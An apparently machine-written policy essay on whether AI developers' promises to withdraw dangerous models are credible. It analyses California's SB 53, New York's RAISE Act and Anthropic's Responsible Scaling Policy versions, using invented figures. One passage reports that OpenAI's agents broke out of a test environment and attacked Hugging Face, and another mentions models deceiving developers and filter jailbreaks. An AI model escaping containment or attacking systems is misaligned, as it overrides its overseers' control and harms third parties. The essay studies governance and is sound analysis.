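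No state law discussed here has an equivalent of Article 93. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

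The framework has to cover certain subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the response to critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use. The law leaves the content of each rule to the developer. The developer then has to do what its framework promises, whether that is to withdraw a model above a threshold or only to "review" it.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the invented company's model brought in $5 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation would equal about five hours of sales. The attorney general could allege several violations, and a public case would also harm the company, but few companies would give up a profitable model just to avoid the fine.

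SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include catastrophic harm, injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The biologists' discovery probably wouldn't qualify, because it revealed a capability before anybody had been harmed. The company could therefore have known for weeks that its safeguards were inadequate without having to tell the state, unless its own framework required it to.

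New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have argued that this rule applied for as long as the model was on sale, although it didn't mention withdrawal. The final version, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, dropped the prohibition and, like California's law, requires developers to write a framework and obey it. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

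The same test applies to Illinois's measure, SB 315. A duty to follow a published framework covers a released model only if the framework does.

States can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. He accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits those practices earned. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

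A court order of that kind could go much further than a $1 million penalty, and in principle a judge might restrict a dangerous product. But this case is mainly about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, not about withdrawing one from customers. A lawsuit also usually takes far longer than the weeks in which an attacker could put together a weapons plan. The quickest American intervention so far was a federal order in June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, and it didn't rely on any of these state laws.

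### Withdrawing a model and keeping one's word

Before 2026, outsiders could have complained if Anthropic had ignored section 6.2, but no law specifically required developers to follow their safety policies. Under SB 53, California can now penalise a company for ignoring a promise in its framework, but the company chooses which promises to include.

A company can, for instance, keep its stricter promises in a different document. When OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), it described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 while section 6.2 was still in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies have good reasons to separate the documents, since lawyers want precise duties and safety teams want room to try things that may not work. But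 a promise to withdraw a model may then be outside the document that the state can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to the promise, though it is harder to prove that a statement was misleading than that a company broke a rule.

SB 53 also lets a developer make a material change to its enforceable framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI has adopted the same period for its own changes. Section 6.2 was better protected in this respect, because Anthropic had promised to publish amendments before they took effect.

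Suppose the invented company had put its promise to withdraw models in its SB 53 framework. On 1 August, its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that they can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. On 2 August, the board deletes the promise. The company has until 1 September to publish the new version, four days after the old promise would have required it to withdraw the model. It could justify the change by saying that the science of evaluation is immature and that competitors sell similar models, and both claims might be true. The attorney general could argue that the company misled the public by leaving the old version on its website in the meantime, but he couldn't enforce the deleted promise.

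An honest company needs some freedom to change its policy. A law that made Anthropic's early testing rules permanent would have forced its staff to keep running tests they no longer trusted. Companies would also make fewer promises if they could never revise them. But the law treats a change the same way whether a company makes it during an uneventful month or the day after a bad test result.

Under Article 93, the Commission could still order a recall after the company's board had deleted its promise. But the Commission has to learn about the danger first, and the company, which holds most of the evidence, might not share it readily. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Commission can fine a developer for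 withholding information, but it has to know enough to ask for the right documents.

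## What would make the promise believable

Outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a company's board can cancel the day after a bad test result. Economists studied this problem long before anyone raised it about AI.

### Why a good plan can become a bad one

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by limiting their own future choices. One of his examples is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his victim go but fears the victim will talk to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't rely on the promise because the victim would have no reason to keep it once free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something that would ruin him if it came out. The kidnapper could then safely release him, since he could reveal the secret if the victim talked.

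Schelling made the same point about companies. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal rights. This right helps the corporation because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why the best plan at the outset may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway. The government then pays for the defences because, although its aims haven't changed, protecting the houses is now its best choice.

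A developer that promises to withdraw a model is in a similar position. It gains trust when it makes the promise and gives up almost nothing at that point. When the promise comes due, the developer already has the trust, and keeping its word means losing revenue. Customers can make this worse in the same way as the people on the flood plain. If they doubt that the developer would ever switch off a popular model, they won't arrange a fallback, and the developer can later point to the hospitals that a shutdown would harm.

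### A test with invented figures

A simple test compares what a company loses by keeping its promise with what it can expect to lose by breaking it. The promise is believable if:

cost of withdrawal ≤ chance that outsiders detect a breach × (penalty + lost trust)

Lost trust here means money: the customers and staff who leave, and the cost of dealing with more suspicious regulators.

Suppose a company earns $2 billion a month from a model, and a replacement would keep 70 percent of that revenue. Withdrawing the model would cost the company $0.6 billion a month, or $1.2 billion over two months. If outsiders have an even chance of detecting a breach, the penalty and the lost trust must together cost at least $2.4 billion, twice what the company would save by breaking its promise. The maximum fine under the relevant part of the EU's AI Act is 3 percent of yearly turnover, which here is $0.72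 billion. Lost trust would have to cost the company the other $1.68 billion. All of these figures are invented except the 3 percent.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of withdrawal | Penalty and lost trust needed | Lost trust needed after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.68 billion |
| The replacement keeps 90 percent of revenue. | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.08 billion |
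| The chance of detection is 90 percent. | $1.2 billion | $1.33 billion | $0.61 billion |
| The chance of detection is 10 percent. | $1.2 billion | $12 billion | $11.28 billion |
| The withdrawal lasts three and a half months, as in the dated example. | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.48 billion |

In the first row, the company would have to lose trust worth 7 percent of its yearly revenue. That's possible, but it's hard to say which customers would leave, since most of them wanted to keep the model. The people with the best reason to object are members of the public who might die in an attack, and many of them aren't customers. Lost trust would probably come mainly from employees, regulators, and the few large buyers that care whether a supplier keeps its promises.

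Reputation also matters less to a company that doesn't expect to need it for long. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry may break its promise and accept ten years of lost trust.

The test is too harsh on companies in one respect, because it assumes that they care only about money. Executives may not want to help anyone make a weapon, and a catastrophe could bankrupt the company anyway. Either reason would make them more willing to withdraw a model than one would expect from the figures. But an outsider can't see how much they care, and may have to judge the promise years later, when other people run the company.

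A believable promise can also be useful if the company never has to withdraw a model. If a withdrawal would cost $1.2 billion, it's worth spending $200 million on filters that reduce the chance of one by more than about 17 percentage points. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the earlier policy with a similar effect, saying that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible and that other companies adopted somewhat similar standards. Nobody can tell how much of that work the company would have done without a promise to withdraw, though avoiding the cost of a withdrawal would be a reason to start early.

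### Six features that strengthen the promise

Each part of the test suggests a way to make the promise more believable.

**A measurable trigger** makes a breach easier to detect. Nobody can show that the company broke its promise if it's unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to follow simple rules so that any departure would be obvious.

**A decision-maker without a stake in sales** doesn't lose a bonus or a job when the company withdraws the model, though the company still loses $1.2 billion. This person also has to be able to overrule the chief executive, who will otherwise decide based on their own interests.

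**Outside visibility** also raises the chance of detection. As the table shows, raising that chance from 10 percent to 50 percent makes the promise far more believable than any fine in the example does. Outsiders have to be able to see test results, because otherwise a company can hide a breach by never announcing that its model crossed the threshold.

**A penalty** for breaking the promise would make it depend less on the company's fear of losing trust. But a penalty can backfire if the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A heavy fine for failing to withdraw a model after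 an official finding would give the company even more reason to avoid that finding. The penalty therefore also has to cover hiding or avoiding the evidence.

**Having a replacement ready** lowers the cost of keeping the promise. In the table, a replacement that retains 90 percent of revenue instead of 70 percent reduces the required loss of trust from $1.68 billion to $80 million. Of these features, it is also the easiest for a company to arrange by itself.

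**Difficulty of amendment** matters because a company can avoid the consequences of breaking a promise by changing it first. Kydland and Prescott suggested that a legislature could delay any change to its economic rules by two years. That would be too long for AI, since the model might have been retired by then. But in the dated example, the company withdrew its model eight weeks after the biologists' discovery, so a three-month notice period would have been enough to stop the board from deleting the promise before then.

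### How Anthropic's version 2.2 scores

The table scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the last one with the promise to withdraw, on each feature. A 0 means the feature was absent, a 1 means it was partly present, and a 2 means it was fully present.

| Feature | What version 2.2 provided | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | The weapons threshold was a matter of judgment, but staff had to retest on a schedule and show that a model was below it. | 1 |
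| Decision-maker without a stake in sales | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. | 0 |
| Outside visibility | The company published summaries of its assessments and commissioned a yearly outside review of procedure, but didn't promise to disclose a decision against withdrawal. | 1 |
| Penalty | The company chose its own corrective action. | 0 |
| Replacement kept ready | The replacement had to be below the threshold, but the company didn't name one or promise to maintain one. | 1 |
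| Difficulty of amendment | The board had to approve changes and the company had to publish them first, but there was no notice period. | 1 |

The total is 4 out of 12, though some of the scores are debatable. One could argue for a 1 on the decision-maker, because the officer's main duty was to reduce catastrophic risk. But the officer was also an employee, and the policy didn't say what would happen if the officer wanted to withdraw a model and the chief executive didn't.

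Anthropic's promises to its own staff raise the score for visibility. If the company had quietly ignored its promise to withdraw or replace a model, an employee would probably have been the first to say so. Anthropic promised to show some employees its reports on models and safeguards with very little removed, and to protect anyone who reported a breach from retaliation. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

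The trigger gets a 1 mainly because it was up to the company to show that a model was safe. The safeguards were no easier to measure than the threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that the policy described the ASL-3 measures as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols. An outsider would therefore have had trouble proving either that the model was over the threshold or that the filters weren't good enough.

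Frequent amendments weakened the promise in practice. Anthropic lists five versions of the policy between September 2023 and February 2026, and it had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Many of the changes were sensible, and section 6.2 hardly changed while it was in force. Still, a customer who wanted to rely on the promise would have had to reread the policy every few months.

The two zeros matter more than the total. With no penalty, lost trust would have to cost the company in the invented example the full $2.4 billion, or 10 percent of yearly revenue. If the chief executive's control over the trigger also reduced the chance of detection to 10 percent, that loss would have to be $12 billion, or half a year's revenue. Some well-informed outsiders didn't believe the promise at the time. Williams and Freund wrote that they were less worried than others about the promise's removal, partly because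 they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

### What independent graders found

Independent researchers have graded whole safety policies, of which a promise to withdraw a model is only a small part. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked all the scores. Companies got fewer points for saying they "may consider" an action than for saying they would take it.

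Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. Anthropic's best result was 49 percent, for governance, and its worst was 21 percent, for thresholds and how a company measures against them. That low score fits the problem with the policy's trigger.

These scores are low partly because SaferAI was comparing a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, and the answer was 51 percent. On governance alone, it was 75 percent. Other companies' policies already contained some checks on executives that Anthropic's lacked:

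- OpenAI's board could reverse a decision by the company's leaders.
- At Naver, the board or its risk management committee made the final decisions.
- G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a standing committee to manage risks from its most advanced models.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all scored zero on that criterion. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that outsiders will detect a breach.

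SaferAI graded the text of the policies, so a company can score well for a process that is badly designed or that it doesn't follow. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write G42's policy, which came third. A company can also change its policy while it is bringing a model to market. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a notice period would have exposed this kind of change.

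The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert graded only some areas and could decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+.

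Anthropic's grade for its safety policy rose after the company removed its promise to withdraw models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave it a C+ in that area while version 2.2 of the policy was in force, and the July edition later gave it a B-. That is a small rise, especially since the panel had gained a member and the weights weren't fixed. The experts also had reasons for the higher grade, such as the new policy's detailed thresholds and its provision for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But someone who followed only the grades wouldn't have known that the promise was gone.

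In the written comments, however, one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse it. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

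Some of the reviewers' complaints concern the same features as the test. They found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. They objected that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI's policy did not connect crossing a threshold to a deployment decision. They also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid the outsiders who tested their models.

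The Seoul commitments show what can happen when a broken promise is easy to detect but carries little penalty. Signatories had agreed to publish a safety policy by early 2025, and anyone could check online whether they had, so a failure to publish was almost certain to be detected. Stelling and colleagues named six signatories that still hadn't published one, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. The agreement was voluntary, and the main consequence was bad publicity. Mistral later came last in the July index. Publishing a document is much easier than withdrawing a model, so a company that won't publish a policy to protect its reputation is unlikely to withdraw a model for the same reason.

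### Could American law punish a broken promise?

Besides the new laws on AI, American consumer protection and securities law might penalize a developer for breaking its promise. No court appears to have ruled on whether breaking a promise in a safety policy violates either kind of law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, but it concerns how OpenAI tested and monitored its models.

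The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deceptive. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, but it must show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. A promise to withdraw a dangerous model might matter to a government agency or a bank, but it would be harder to show that it mattered to somebody who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

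A first offence usually leads to an order, not a large fine. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over its handling of users' privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating that order. The penalty was about twice what the invented example requires, but it came seven years after the order. A developer deciding whether to switch off a model this month might not worry much about a penalty that would come years later, and only after a second offence.

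State law can apply to a company's public statements about its own conduct as well as its advertisements. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let a case against Nike proceed over statements defending conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The parties settled the following year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were misleading.

Investors can sue separately under federal securities law, which bans false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. They generally have to show that the company knew its statement was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was, and that they lost money as a result. Courts have often dismissed cases about vague ethical language. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court held that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics was aspirational, so investors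 couldn't sue over its chief executive's violations of it.

Investors have had more success suing over more specific claims about safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors argued that the company had misled them about its safety record. A judge allowed the case to go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. Section 6.2, in which Anthropic wrote that it "will de-deploy the model", was more specific than a code of ethics, so it might have been closer to Massey's claims than to Hewlett-Packard's. But $265 million would cover only about a sixth of the $1.68 billion gap in the example. Investors also tend to sue after a disaster has lowered the value of their shares, and the promise is supposed to prevent the disaster.

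Both kinds of case are much harder to win if the company openly changes its promise before it comes due. A promise about the future isn't false just because the company later drops it. An investor would need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, such as an email in which executives agreed never to switch off their best product.

A developer could create its own penalty by writing the promise into its contracts with customers, which would give them Schelling's right to sue. But American courts generally won't enforce a contractual payment far larger than the harm it compensates for. A customer who kept the better model for two extra months has suffered almost no harm, and the people the breach endangered have no contract with the company.

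### The case for flexibility

A promise can be too strong. Suppose the invented company had agreed to withdraw its model automatically if the model reached a certain score on a biology test. A false alarm would force the company to withdraw a harmless product. Customers would lose a tool that some used for medical research, and they might move to an older model that is easier to jailbreak. If three out of every four alarms were false, the company would spend $4.8 billion on withdrawals for each dangerous model it withdrew. That could be worthwhile for the public if it prevented a pandemic, but the company and its customers would bear the losses.

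Williams and Freund make a different argument for dropping a promise that a company won't keep. They thought that if Anthropic couldn't provide adequate safeguards, it could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they accepted that the promise had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously.

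Their argument is convincing against a promise with the weaknesses of version 2.2, but less so against such promises in general, because a company that finds its promise unbelievable can also strengthen it. Williams and Freund themselves thought that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

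Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposed a middle way between a rigid rule and complete discretion, in which a government could overrule its central bank but would incur a penalty for doing so. The government would then step in only during a real emergency. Anthropic's escape clause included a small penalty of this kind. If the company lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

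A developer could apply the same idea to withdrawal. Once it could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, it would have two weeks to convince an outside panel that its interim measures worked. If it failed, the model would go offline automatically. The panel could grant an extension or let an ambulance service keep using the model, but it would have to publish its reasons. In the dated example, the company would have had to convince the panel by 15 August, four days after its testers first got past the filters, and the model would probably have gone offline two weeks earlier than it did.

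This would still require a panel that understood the tests, saw the results and didn't depend on the company for its income. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that broad outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand.

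## The competition argument and the end of Anthropic's clause

Anthropic dropped its promise and gave competition between developers as the main reason for rewriting the policy. It could instead have strengthened the promise, for example by naming a replacement model or adding a notice period for amendments.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no equivalent of section 6.2. Anthropic no longer promised to withdraw a model whose filters had failed, to replace it with a weaker one, or to delete weights it couldn't protect. Later versions haven't restored these promises. The newest appears to be version 3.4, from 8 July. On 12 November, Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was still its August risk report.

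The purpose of the policy also changed. In version 2.2, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, Anthropic aims to make sure that its models do the world more good than harm. A model that fails the old test can still pass the new one. If the invented company's model can coach weapon makers but also helps thousands of medical researchers, the company might conclude that the world is better off if it keeps selling the model.

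Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the basic weapons threshold, it plans to keep its filters and other protections at least as strong as they are now. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but won't guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting. It doesn't say what it will do with a released model if its safeguards fail.

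Two new kinds of document replace parts of the old policy. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. Discovering a problem with a model already on sale doesn't require an extra analysis. Anthropic could therefore have waited until its next regular report, possibly in winter, to cover the biologists' July discovery.

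The other document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters since April. That is progress, and a company that finds its own jailbreaks early is less likely to need to withdraw a model. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal wouldn't have obliged it to do anything about a model on sale.

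The new policy is stricter than section 6.2 in one respect. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose (a *marginal risk* argument). If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Section 6.2 only required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to show them the plan for interim measures. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must also explain any benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models". This is probably the closest the new policy comes to addressing whether a released model should stay on sale.

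### The three scenarios in Appendix A

What remains of the promise to stop is in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic lists three scenarios:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
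- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and will delay as needed until it does.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

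If instead a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind Anthropic, neither promise to delay applies, even though this is when two dangerous models are most likely to be on sale at once.

The promises to delay also cover fewer dangers than they seem to, because "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, not the one for weapons. If the invented company had adopted version 3.4 and no competitor's model could do the biology coaching, Appendix A would still not have required it to do anything. Yet the company could hardly have cited competition as a reason to keep selling the model, since dangerous users would have had no competitor to switch to.

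Anthropic may already have met the research threshold. Zinner, who lists a bot as his co-author, quotes a share filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it didn't think that model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain.

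METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

The first scenario includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the filing may meet half of its requirements. But the filing doesn't say which future models the company has in mind or when it expects them. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to imagine while OpenAI and Google are developing their own.

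In April 2026 Anthropic added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" for safety in other cases too. The sentence wasn't in version 3.0. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause and was only saying so more clearly. Any company is free to pause, so the sentence gives outsiders little more to rely on. At most, someone could later ask Anthropic to show that it had considered pausing.

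### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for the change starts from the claim that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, not just one. That was already true when Anthropic made the promise in 2024, and the policy then had an escape clause for it. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which responsible developers stop while careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen". If it had arisen, the old clause would have allowed Anthropic to respond. The best reply to this objection is Williams and Freund's point that using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate its own risk.

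Anthropic next argues that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine in February that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In June, according to Quartz (2026), the company argued that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads the field.

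Whether that's right depends on how far ahead the developer is and how long it stops. A company with a six-month lead can pause for two months and still be in front. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he also wants companies to slow down enough to be safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that this danger is an objection to a pause that leaves those states out, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

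The last premise is that a responsible developer that stops will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Amodei's version is the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent for other companies. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for first place. The premise therefore supports staying close to the front, but not the stronger conclusion that a developer must never fall behind.

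The premise of the competition argument can also support withdrawal. If a developer's influence comes from showing that responsible practices are possible, withdrawing a model would be one of the most visible demonstrations it could give. Competitors could ignore a withdrawal, but they could also ignore a risk report.

### People who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the promises Anthropic was giving up in version 3.0. Some had presumably taken jobs there because of them. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top supports this: he says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. If safety promises bring in staff, withdrawing the promises later is a loss for the people who joined because of them.

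Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change by writing that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal for him and others who wanted such policies. They had hoped to build agreement about what the dangers were. They had also hoped that governments with the will to act would treat companies' practices as a minimum for regulation, and that without such governments, the practices might be the best protection available.

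This explains why Karnofsky doesn't see the change as a betrayal, but it doesn't fully answer people who relied on what Anthropic had said. In 2023 the company told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy, and readers who took that seriously hadn't misunderstood. If voluntary practices are supposed to become a minimum for regulation, removing one also lowers that minimum. He could reply that lawmakers gain nothing from copying a promise that no company would keep, which is fair if Anthropic wouldn't have kept it.

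Anthropic did warn its readers, since version 2.2 contained an escape clause and let the board amend the policy. A lawyer would have noticed both, but most people don't read a promise to withdraw a dangerous model as one that the company's board can reverse.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, saying that version 3 abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". As thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included very aggressive biology filters, a delay to Claude Mythos, support for California's SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

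Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. It doesn't replace a promise, because an outsider can only compile such a list after the company has acted. A hospital deciding whether to arrange a fallback needs to know in advance what the company will do.

### Withdrawing one model is different from pausing

Anthropic dropped its promises to pause training and to withdraw a model for the same reason. Its argument is about a developer that pauses development while others continue. This applies directly to the training pause in section 6.2, but much less well to withdrawal, because a company that withdraws a model could still be free to train successors.

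A company that withdraws one model still has its researchers and its other products. In the earlier example with invented figures, the company lost $1.2 billion over two months, or 5 percent of its $24 billion annual revenue. That loss would hurt the company but wouldn't stop it from competing. It could even do research with some of the computing power that had served the customers it lost. So the premise that the weakest developers will set the pace barely applies here, because the company would still be working at the frontier.

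The competition argument is somewhat stronger if the withdrawal is long. Customers who have rebuilt their software around a competitor's model may not return, and investors may be less willing to fund the developer's next model. A small developer with only one successful product might not survive. These risks are reasons to prepare a good replacement, keep the withdrawal short, and perhaps promise less if the company is small, but they are much weaker reasons for one of the largest developers to promise nothing.

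It also matters whether employees lose access to the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell by how much. If researchers depend on a model every day, withdrawing it from them as well as from customers would be close to pausing development, and the competition argument would apply almost fully.

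Limiting internal access instead of ending it would avoid most of that problem. This is less safe than a full withdrawal, but it would still protect the public from the coaching and would disrupt the company's research much less.

### Where the dangerous users would go

A different version of the argument does apply to withdrawing a single model. If the people who want to misuse it switch to a competitor's model, withdrawal may achieve nothing or make things worse.

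Suppose that 100 people are trying to get weapons coaching from the invented company's model, and that each has a 1 percent chance of getting enough help to succeed. On average, one of them will. Now the company withdraws the model. A share *s* of these people moves to a competitor, whose model is *k* times as risky for each of them. The rest give up, or stay with the replacement model, which can't do the coaching. The new risk is *s* × *k* times the old one, so withdrawal lowers the risk only if

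*s* × *k* < 1

The table uses a share of 0.6, which means that 60 of the 100 move.

| Competitor's model | *s* × *k* | Expected successes after withdrawal | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as risky | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 | Falls by 10 percent |
| Twice as risky | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 1.2 | Rises by 20 percent |
| Can't do the coaching at all | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0 | Disappears |

With this share, withdrawing the model does more harm than good if the competitor's model is more than about 1.67 times as risky. A careful company could therefore have an honest reason not to withdraw a model. But it would need good evidence about the competitor's safeguards, which is hard for it to collect. Nobody knows the share either, and a company that wants to keep selling can easily assume that it is high.

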